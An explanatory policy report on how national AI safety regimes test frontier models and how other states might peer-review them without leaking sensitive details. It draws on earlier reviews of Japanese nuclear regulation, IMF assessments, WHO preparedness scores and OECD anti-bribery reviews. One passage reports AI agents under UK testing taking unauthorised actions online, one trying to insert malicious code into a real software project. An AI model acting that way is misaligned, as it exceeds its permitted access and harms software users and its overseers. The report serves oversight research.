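# Peer review of national AI safety regimes without revealing sensitive details

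## What a national AI safety regime does, and why outsiders cannot easily judge it

A national AI safety regime is the set of laws, public bodies and procedures through which a state tests frontier AI models and acts on the results. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Governments test them because a model that can repair a hospital's software can also find security flaws in it, and one that tutors chemistry students might help somebody through the hard steps of making a weapon. Some governments also worry about models acting on their own, against the wishes of the people running them. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. A state's national evaluator is the public body that runs these tests. The best known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates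 from November 2023.

Much of this testing happens in secret, often for good reasons, but people in other countries depend on it. A model released in San Francisco may be in use in Nairobi and Seoul the same day, and the governments there have to decide how much weight to give an American or British test result. In banking supervision, aviation and nuclear safety, governments have handled similar questions through peer review, in which experts from other states assess a state's regime against an agreed standard. Peer review is awkward to apply to AI because a national evaluator is not allowed to share most of the evidence that would settle whether it is competent.

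### One model's passage through a regime

A national AI safety regime gets access to a model, tests it, makes findings, reaches a decision and follows up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026, went through the American version of this process, and its case shows roughly how much outsiders get to see.

The national evaluator needs access to the model, ideally before the public has it. The quality of that access varies a good deal. The evaluator may get the same connection as a customer, a version with the safety filters switched off, or the developer's own records of how it trained the system. Before launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI gave the US government a preview of the model's capabilities and of its release plans. The public knows this because OpenAI said so in a statement, quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article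 from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

The evaluator's staff then test the model by asking it questions with known answers, seeing how far it can break into a simulated company network, or trying to talk it into giving instructions it should refuse. They often reduce the model's safeguards and give it access to the open internet, as *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes, because ordinary conditions would hide some of what the model can do. The results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill. An unskilled evaluator can get a poor performance out of a dangerous model and report it as harmless, and that report will look the same as one on a model that really is harmless.

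Next, an evaluator has to decide from the scores whether the model has crossed a threshold that matters, and state how sure they are. It is unclear which threshold GPT-5.6 had approached. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the American process ran that summer without published criteria or defined timelines.

Outsiders can see the decision more easily. OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and gave the government their names. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

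Follow-up means checking that the developer fixed the problems the evaluator found, watching for incidents, and testing again when the model changes. It gets the least attention, and a regime can fail at it for a long time before anyone notices. De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 episode left open when the government's time limit starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it expires. Outsiders can date the restricted launch and the release, but they cannot tell from those dates whether the testing in between was any good.

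### The United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Nearly all of its provisions on model testing are in the third section. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

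The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms cover that access. The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. Under the last clause, none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

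The benchmarks cover hacking, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached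 an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public may also have lost an older source of information, the model assessments published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian testing body that began as the US AI Safety Institute. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told the center to stop publishing them days after Trump signed the order.

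The dispute over whether the scheme is voluntary concerns events outside the order's text. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which made them unavailable to the public. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). In July CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases.

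The government's claim that the scheme is voluntary rests on the order's disclaimer and on that denial. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that together they do, since every developer has now seen what can happen to one that falls out with Washington. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, infers OpenAI's motive from the timing, while OpenAI itself spoke only of "ongoing engagement" with the government. Conner also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer deciding whether to refuse the government will consider the export controls as well as the disclaimer. Anyone assessing the American regime would likewise have to look at what officials did in particular cases, whatever the scheme is called.

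Newer layers also rest on promises. In September six developers signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the plan is not legally binding. In December the companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In October the White House task force on AI called incident reporting mandatory, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) found no mention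 of enforcement or penalties in the reported statement.

Another weakness of the design, which even an insider could not easily correct, is that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, since they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Other governments would still have to take the results of this domestic check on trust.

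### The United Kingdom

AISI has a strong reputation but almost no legal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model without new legislation. The paper credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release, a count taken from the annual report of the government department that houses it.

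AISI needs the developers' agreement to test new models, and in practice it also needs the developers' home government not to object. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished with them. The administration wanted US systems secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Washington dropped the request in October, the Telegraph reported, followed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access.

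AISI also depends on developers' consent after a test, since it cannot order stronger safeguards or delay a release. Wählisch sees an imbalance in this, because an institute that criticises a developer too sharply risks losing access to its next model, while the developer can cite the government's testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response adequate. He gives no example of AISI softening a finding for this reason, but the incentive exists, and an outsider who sees only the published summary cannot rule out that it has happened.

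Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute but has not yet settled which authority could demand corrective action when the institute's researchers find a serious problem.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's rules are the easiest to read because they are in a statute. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees this. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent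 of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. On the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Outsiders can look up these powers but cannot easily judge how well the AI Office uses them, because confidentiality duties in the same Act cover much of the evidence.

China's regime, by contrast, focuses mainly on content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service able to shape opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, the developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90 per cent. Most of the risks the document lists concern content, especially political content, along with discrimination and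 infringement of rights. A later government framework on AI safety does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance. A foreign expert could confirm that the filing system exists but would learn little about whether Chinese testers would notice a model that can design a pathogen.

### What a regime has to keep secret

In this field, "sensitive details" covers four kinds of secrets that hinder reviewers: hazardous knowledge, unpublished test questions, developers' trade secrets and national security information. Who is harmed by a leak depends on the kind of secret.

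Hazardous knowledge is information that helps somebody cause mass harm. One example is the transcript of a test in which a model with its filters turned off corrects a mistake in a plan for growing a dangerous virus. If the transcript leaks, nobody can retrieve it, and the victims could be people anywhere. The test's marking scheme is as dangerous as the model's answers, because it has to include the correct answers.

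Unpublished test questions are sensitive even when they are harmless in themselves. If a set of network break-in exercises that an evaluator spent months building begins to circulate, it may end up in the training data of the next model, which then scores well from memory. A developer could also train a model to fail those exercises and little else. In either case, the evaluator's months of work are wasted and later scores mislead everyone who relies on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure", which withholds weapons-related datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument.

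A developer's trade secrets include how it trained a model and how its safeguards fit together. These details are very valuable to competitors, so a leak hurts the developer first. If the regime relies on developers' consent, a leak also hurts the national evaluator, because the developer may refuse to work with it again.

National security information includes, for example, a list of unrepaired flaws that a model found in government software. Leaking that list would harm the state and every user of the software. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems creates a target for attackers. A review team would create another target if it took copies home.

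De Mooy argues that the exact score at which the NSA starts to worry about a model need not be secret, even though it hints at what American networks can withstand. For decades, US export-control rules published plain thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. By the same reasoning, secrecy should cover technical findings but not the fact that a test took place, how long it lasted or how it came out. This matters for peer review because a regime can also hide poor work by calling it "sensitive". Reviewers need to reject some claims of secrecy to learn anything, but they will not get access unless they accept others.

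### Peer review and its neighbours

An audit checks an organisation against set criteria, usually from its records, and the auditor often works for a fee. The auditors that American developers have promised to hire will examine companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over 100 signatories, sets out what would make such outsiders credible. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings, and the evaluators should keep full editorial control. These conditions apply only partly to reviews of states. A government under review does not usually own the experts another government sends, but it may have favours to trade with their employer.

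In accreditation, a recognised body certifies only that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests, as the UK Accreditation Service does for British laboratories. Accreditation would show that an AI evaluator has sound procedures and trained staff, but not whether ministers read its reports or anybody acts on them.

Treaty verification is designed on the suspicion that states may cheat. States accept a binding obligation, and inspectors with a legal right of entry check whether they comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical plants. A finding of cheating can have serious consequences, so inspected states try to limit what inspectors see.

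Peer review generally rests on cooperation. The reviewers do the same job in their own countries, examine every stage of the work from access to follow-up, and end with recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has run such reviews for decades, treats helping the reviewed state improve as their main purpose. That makes it easier for a state to invite reviewers, but also easier for the reviewers to be lenient with colleagues who may review them next year.

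### Telling a strong regime from a weak one

Whatever a state shows its reviewers, the value of the showing depends on one thing. A demonstration is credible only if a weak regime would find it hard to produce. The idea comes from economics, where Michael Spence worked it out in 1973 for job applicants: a diploma can tell an employer something about ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it costlier to obtain. For regimes, let *b* be the benefit of being thought strong, and let *c*ₛ and *c*ᵥᵥ be what a given demonstration costs a strong and a weak regime. The demonstration separates them when

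*c*ₛ ≤ *b* < *c*ᵥᵥ.

Only a strong regime then finds it worth doing. If both costs fall below *b*, weak regimes do it too, so outsiders can't use it to tell the two apart.

Cost is sometimes the wrong measure, because a weak evaluator may be unable to do a thing at any price. The same point then works in probabilities. An observer's odds that a regime is strong, after seeing a demonstration, equal the earlier odds multiplied by

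P(demonstration | strong) / P(demonstration | weak).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a regime is strong. If 95 in 100 strong regimes and 90 in 100 weak ones could publish an impressive testing framework, seeing one raises that estimate to about 51 per cent. If 80 in 100 strong regimes but only 10 in 100 weak ones could pass some harder trial, a pass raises it from 50 to about 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer can read many documents and still learn little about a regime's strength if weak regimes could produce them almost as easily as strong ones.

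Most of what states now offer as evidence could come from a weak institute, which can also issue guidance, sign agreements with developers and appear in their launch documents. The dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has found are better evidence, since a poor evaluator would presumably find fewer, though an outsider cannot tell how serious they were or how many it missed. In July 2026 AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. AISI's own staff spotted the behaviour and the institute published it. Doing so could harm its reputation, so it counts in favour of the institute's candour. But AISI also admitted that it had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did, which counts against its controls.

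An evaluator could prove its skill by handing over its tests, the transcripts and the models' answers, but that would reveal every kind of sensitive detail. Peer review of AI regimes therefore needs demonstrations that a weak regime cannot fake and that do not reveal too much.

### The International Network

The natural place to look for peer review of these regimes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network aims to advance the science of evaluation and make results comparable across countries, and its members have run some tests jointly.

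The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in Seoul in 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and logging what happened. It could supply part of a standard for judging a national evaluator, but AISI's account of the Network's work describes no arrangement for one member to assess another's regime. The nearest equivalents elsewhere serve different purposes. UNESCO has a method for governments to assess their own readiness for AI, and the OECD collects reports that developers write about themselves. No true peer review of a national AI safety regime appears to have taken place yet.

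Membership also would not guarantee that a state could let others inspect its regime. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether the American framework bars developers from sharing their models with foreign governments at all.

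## Deciding whether to hold a review: what earlier peer reviews changed

Nobody has yet peer-reviewed a national AI safety regime, so a government deciding whether to invite reviewers has to learn from other fields. It needs to know whether reviewers tend to find the weaknesses that later cause disasters, and whether governments fix the weaknesses that reviewers find. Reviewers' record of finding such weaknesses is mostly discouraging, but governments have a better record of fixing what reviewers find, at least where they face consequences for ignoring a review.

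### Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team to Tokyo to review the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. Less than four years later a tsunami wrecked one of those plants, Fukushima Daiichi. A full published review of a regulator from so soon before such a failure is rare.

Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French nuclear safety authority, spent six days in Japan interviewing officials, watching an inspection and visiting a power station. A smaller group had gone through NISA's self-assessment in February. IAEA staff describe these missions as a way for regulators to learn from each other, "neither an inspection nor an audit".

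One of NISA's problems was visible in the organisation chart. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, NISA sat within the energy agency of Japan's economy ministry, which was responsible for energy supply, including nuclear energy. IAEA standards require a regulator to be effectively independent of anybody who promotes the technology. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) declared NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly in future. In these reviews, a "suggestion" ranks below a "recommendation".

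The reviewers were just as mild about the risk of severe accidents. Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because its plants were "considered to be adequately safe" without them. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The reviewers suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to them, but left this out of their five high-priority items, which included a staffing plan, a better management system, and frank but formal relations with industry.

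The wave that reached Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 was more than 14 metres high, but the plant's defences could withstand only 5.7 metres. A new IAEA team reported in *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) that NISA had never reviewed or approved the extra protection added after 2002. The plans for severe accidents also could not cope with several failures at once. The 2007 reviewers had noticed the gap, but they described it without conveying any urgency.

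The 2007 team seem to have misread NISA's relationship with the industry. They wrote that NISA "seems to direct and overrule operating organizations" when it should have been listening to them, and they urged more mutual trust. They also praised NISA's programme for managing its relations with industry and others as a model of good practice. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. The commission concluded that relations between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports. Kurokawa, the commission's chairman, later co-wrote an article that blamed collusion between the industry, the ministries and the regulators. A few days of meetings may show reviewers mainly how a regulator and its companies behave in front of visitors.

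Some of the team's findings were good. The reviewers noticed that accidents abroad rarely led to changes in Japan unless something similar had happened at a Japanese plant, and they formally recommended that NISA make operators learn from foreign experience. This advice might have mattered a great deal, because a flood had disabled safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

Japan did little with some of this advice. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said that the 2007 mission had raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them, according to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). Japan also hadn't had the usual follow-up visit by the time of the accident. The 2011 team called for one, and wrote that the 2007 review had already highlighted both the unclear division of roles between NISA and a second safety body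 and doubts about NISA's independence. The 2007 reviewers did highlight the unclear roles, but the 2011 team overstated what they had written about independence. The original reports are therefore a better guide to how well a review programme works than its organisers' later summaries.

Japan replaced NISA in 2012. An IAEA (2016) team found the new regulator independent and transparent but in need of more technical competence, and again raised concerns about inspections. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that the leader of a follow-up mission credited the regulator with many steps to improve its programmes. Japan had ignored a finding about inspections after the earlier review but acted on a similar one after this review. The later review had a follow-up visit, but it also came after Fukushima, and we can't tell from one country's history which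 of the two made the difference.

### Iceland and Ireland before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which is similar to peer review. IMF staff and experts from other countries' central banks and supervisors examine a country's banks and the officials who oversee them.

The IMF updated its assessment of Ireland's financial system in 2006. The assessors saw that property lending and household debt were growing fast, but they thought the outlook was positive and the main banks could absorb a range of shocks. Two years later the Irish government had to guarantee the banks' debts, and the rescue eventually cost about 64 billion euros. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the central bank after the crash, led an official inquiry in 2010 and counted the IMF's favourable verdict among the things that had reassured Irish officials. If he was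 right, the assessment may have done harm by making officials less worried about a weakness the assessors had failed to measure.

Iceland's update came in the summer of 2008. Its banks had grown from about the size of the national economy in 2003 to nearly ten times its size in 2007. The assessors warned that the vulnerabilities were high, but also reported that the banks met the regulatory minimums and that stress tests suggested resilience. The three largest banks failed that October. The stress tests had started from the banks' books, and an Icelandic parliamentary commission later found that much of the capital on those books would be worthless in a crisis because the banks had lent heavily to people buying the banks' own shares.

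In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why staff had missed so much before the 2008 financial crisis. It blamed groupthink, a belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, and analytical methods that left out the links between banks and the wider economy. It also found that staff had little incentive to contradict the authorities of powerful member states.

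People remember the reviews of Japan, Ireland and Iceland because disasters followed. A review that led a regulator to prevent an accident would leave little evidence, so nobody can work out a failure rate from famous failures. A better test would be to check whether the scores predicted anything across all the countries that received one.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) unintentionally set up such a test when it introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016. A country scores its own ability to detect and contain outbreaks, rating each indicator from 1 to 5, and a visiting team then discusses and adjusts the scores. More than a hundred countries had been evaluated by the time COVID-19 spread around the world.

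Najmul Haider and colleagues published an early comparison in *Epidemiology & Infection* in 2020. They checked whether countries with higher evaluation scores had found their first case sooner and had fewer deaths per million by 1 July 2020. The correlation between scores and deaths was weak, at 0.37, and higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths, not fewer. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers could not detect an effect: each additional point on the score multiplied expected deaths by 0.99, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.02. The share of people aged 65 and over predicted deaths much better. How soon a country found its first case depended mostly on how much travel it had from China.

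A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between the preparedness indices it tested, including the WHO scores, and infection or fatality rates, even after adjusting those rates for factors such as age. Trust in government and trust between people were more clearly associated with lower infection rates.

These results do not prove that the evaluators measured the wrong things. Prepared countries test more people and record more of their deaths, which by itself makes them look worse. Rich countries tend to score well and have older populations. A later study in *BMJ Global Health*, by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, used estimates of excess deaths to correct for under-reporting and adjusted for age. With those corrections, countries that did better on a different index, the Global Health Security Index, had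 lower mortality. Haider and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.82 between that index and the WHO scores, so higher WHO scores might also correlate with lower mortality after the same corrections.

Still, the scores covered laboratories, plans and trained staff, and in 2020 much depended on whether politicians used these resources and whether the public cooperated. An AI review could likewise find that a national evaluator has excellent tests but miss that the minister doesn't read the results.

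### Which states ask for a review

Most peer reviews are voluntary, which makes their effects hard to measure. A government that invites foreign experts to inspect its regulator may already have decided to reform it. The regulator will then probably improve even if the review has no effect, and people will credit the review for the improvement.

Let *Y*₁ be how much a regime improves if it has a review and *Y*₀ how much it improves without one. Write *R* for the states that had reviews and *N* for those that did not. A simple comparison of the two groups gives

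E[*Y*₁ | *R*] − E[*Y*₀ | *N*] = E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *R*] + (E[*Y*₀ | *R*] − E[*Y*₀ | *N*]).

The first term on the right is the effect of the review. The term in brackets is the head start that the volunteers had anyway. Suppose that on some scale the reviewed regimes improve by 12 points and the others by 4. If the volunteers would have gained 9 points without any visitors, the review added only 3 of the apparent 8. (These numbers are invented.)

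When reviews are voluntary, reviewers can also miss problems because states decline a review or limit its scope. Before 2008 neither the United States nor China had been through the IMF's full financial assessment, although the financial crisis began with American mortgages. In 2010 the IMF made the stability part of the assessment compulsory for 25 financial centres. Japan did volunteer for a review, but it asked the 2007 team to look at the safety of nuclear power plants and leave out radiation protection.

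Public blacklists have a different selection problem because their publishers pick the worst performers, which have the most room to improve and might have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. In either case researchers need a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the review. The best attempt at one comes from a study of bribery in Vietnam.

### Bribery in Vietnam

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, commits states to prosecute companies that bribe officials abroad. Signatories review one another in phases. In the first two phases, reviewers looked at the text of each country's laws and how officials applied it. The third phase, launched in December 2009, examined whether governments were punishing anyone. Reviewers visited each country and published a report that discussed particular cases, and the country could not block it. They wrote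 that Australia had brought only one prosecution from 28 referrals, which was "of serious concern".

Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, asked whether this third phase changed how companies behaved. They used annual surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam, which had 10,064 responses, and limited their main analysis to the 5,689 from companies that had arrived after 2005. About 59 per cent of foreign investors there came from countries that had signed the convention, mostly Japan and South Korea. Those from countries that had not signed came mainly from Taiwan, Singapore and China.

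Companies are reluctant to admit to bribery, so the researchers used a list experiment. They gave a random half of the companies a list of three harmless things a company might do to speed up its registration, and asked only how many it had done. The other half got the same list plus an informal payment. No individual answer reveals a bribe, but the difference between the two averages shows how common bribes are. The averages were 1.629 and 1.882, so about 25 per cent had paid.

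Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that entered Vietnam before 2010 with those that entered later. The share paying bribes fell by 8 percentage points, from about 30 per cent, among signatory companies, but rose from about 21 per cent to nearly 27 among the rest. After allowing for industry, company size and other differences, they put the effect of the third phase at 19.3 percentage points. The standard error was 7.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 34.

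Most of that effect comes from the comparison group. In the same model, bribery by non-signatory companies rose by 14.4 points. Bribery by signatory companies therefore fell by only about 5 points, and the other 14 are an increase they avoided. Jensen and Malesky assume that without the convention, signatory companies' bribery would also have risen as Vietnam's economy opened up and there was more to bribe for. That is plausible, but much of the estimated effect depends on it.

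They also separated countries that had investigated or punished at least one foreign briber from countries that had done nothing. Companies from the countries that had done nothing bribed about as much as before. Bribery by companies from the other countries fell 22.5 points relative to non-signatories, or about 8 points after adding back the general rise. Being named in a report may therefore have kept some companies from bribing more, but they seem to have needed a realistic chance of prosecution to bribe less. The estimate for countries that did nothing is too imprecise to be sure. In a separate comparison, bribery by Japanese and South Korean companies also fell about 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, even though there was hardly any enforcement in Japan or South Korea.

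The reviews probably helped bring about some of the prosecutions. Signatories opened about 80 investigations in the four years before the third phase and about 150 in the four years after it. Britain passed the Bribery Act in 2010, partly to meet its commitments under the convention, and the estimated share of British companies paying bribes in Vietnam dropped from 45 to 24 per cent. Yet more than half of the convention's members did little or nothing to enforce it. Drago Kos, who chaired the OECD's working group, said of its members that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

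Two features of the survey could mislead anyone measuring the effect of a review. When the researchers asked about bribery directly, the share of signatory companies refusing to answer rose from 26 to 33 per cent after the third phase began, which would have looked like a fall in bribery. The list experiment avoided that problem but counted only bribes that companies paid themselves, so a company that started paying through a local law firm would have appeared to improve.

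Later work makes the result less encouraging. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) studied what they call "regulatory leakage", in which a rule reduces bad conduct among those it covers and increases it among their competitors. If Japanese companies stop paying bribes, a Taiwanese company may gain more by paying one. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* describes the rise in bribery among companies from non-member countries as large enough to offset the fall among the others. If the convention caused that rise, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without it, and the 19.3 points overstate how much companies from signatory countries improved. The convention would also have shifted bribery between companies without reducing the total. AI regimes could have the same problem if strict testing in reviewed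 states led developers to release models first from states that nobody reviews.

### Grey lists and aviation ratings

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its members review one another's compliance. Countries with serious failings can be placed on a public "grey list", and those with the worst failings go on a blacklist. FATF cannot impose fines, so any effect the lists have must come from how others respond to them.

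Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that FATF's list puts pressure on governments through banks and investors. If they trust FATF's judgement, they treat a listed country as riskier and may lend it less, which gives its government a reason to comply. In her statistical comparison, listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing up to standard faster than unlisted ones. The comparison does not measure whether those laws helped governments catch more criminals.

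Estimates of the financial damage vary. In a 2021 IMF working paper on 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. In 2016, Matthew Collin and colleagues found a milder effect in records of international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no clear change in the number they sent.

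Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubt the market explanation altogether in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper they call a work in progress. Their results are in line with earlier studies that also questioned that explanation. Listed governments may still have responded for other reasons, such as embarrassment or pressure from larger states. A listing also coincides with an agreed action plan and repeated meetings with FATF officials, so even a perfect estimate of its effect would not show which part of the package produced it.

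The consequences of a bad rating are easier to see in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. If it finds that a government does not, it puts the country in Category 2, and that country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The UN's aviation body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also audits national regulators and publishes any "significant safety concern" that a state fails to resolve in time. Other governments can then restrict that state's airlines as they see fit.

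India fell to Category 2 in January 2014, when its airlines wanted to expand in America. One of the American complaints was that India had too few flight inspectors. India hired more and regained its earlier rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023.

Thailand is a more useful case because it had two bad ratings with different consequences. ICAO published a safety concern about it in June 2015, and Japan and South Korea, both important markets for Thai airlines, blocked new flights. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator within months and began recertifying its airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. The United States also downgraded Thailand in December 2015, but Thai Airways had already stopped flying to the US. Thailand did not regain its American rating until April 2025. Thailand moved much faster where its airlines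 had more to lose, but the contrast is only suggestive because ICAO and the United States apply different tests.

These aviation cases show that a government can reorganise a regulator quickly under commercial pressure. They have no comparison group, so they do not show how many accidents the reorganisations prevented.

### Advice, publicity and penalties

The evidence is weakest that advice alone changes what governments do. Japan did not act on the 2007 finding on inspections for years. Governments surely adopt some of the recommendations they receive, but when they invited the reviewers, it is hard to tell whether the advice changed their minds or helped them justify something they already wanted to do.

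The OECD reviews offer the best evidence that publicity helps, because Jensen and Malesky measured what companies did and had a comparison group. Even there, publicity without prosecutions seems at most to have stopped companies' behavior from getting worse.

Penalties have the best support of the three, if the term includes both legal punishment and lost business. Bribery fell most clearly among companies whose home governments punished it, grey-listed countries changed their laws faster, and Thailand hurried when it was losing routes. The grey-list evidence is less certain because how the lists work is still disputed.

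A penalty can only push a government to fix problems that the reviewers have found. Even if the IMF had been able to fine Ireland in 2006, it would have had no reason to. Penalties also make an honest review harder to get, since a government that expects to lose business over a bad result has more reason to hide its problems and lobby the reviewers.

### When a review of an AI regime would be worth its cost

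Suppose there is a chance *w* that a national AI regime has a serious weakness nobody has dealt with. Reviewers find it with probability *d*, and if they do, the state fixes it with probability *a*, which prevents harm *L*. If they miss it, other states rely on the regime more than they should, which adds harm *F*. The review costs *C*, including the risk that sensitive details leak. It is worth holding if

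*w*[*d* × *a* × *L* − (1 − *d*) × *F*] > *C*.

If a review finds three in ten serious weaknesses and the state fixes half of those, the review would do more harm than good, even if it were free, unless *L* were nearly five times *F*. If reviewers found seven in ten and the state fixed seven in ten of those, *L* would need to be only about six-tenths of *F*. These figures are made up, and the formula leaves out the benefit to other states, which can learn from an ignored finding not to rely on the reviewed state. But it shows why a superficial review can be worse than none. A government that cannot give reviewers enough access to find serious problems should not ask them for an overall verdict.

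Reviewers are more likely to find those problems if they see the regime at work. For an AI regime, they would need to follow at least one real model from the developer's first contact with the national evaluator to the final decision, and check the evaluator's figures against evidence the evaluator did not produce. The IMF's stress tests in Iceland lacked that independent check of the figures. If the reviewed state offers only interviews and policy documents, other states should treat the visit as an exchange of experience and draw no conclusions about whether the testing works.

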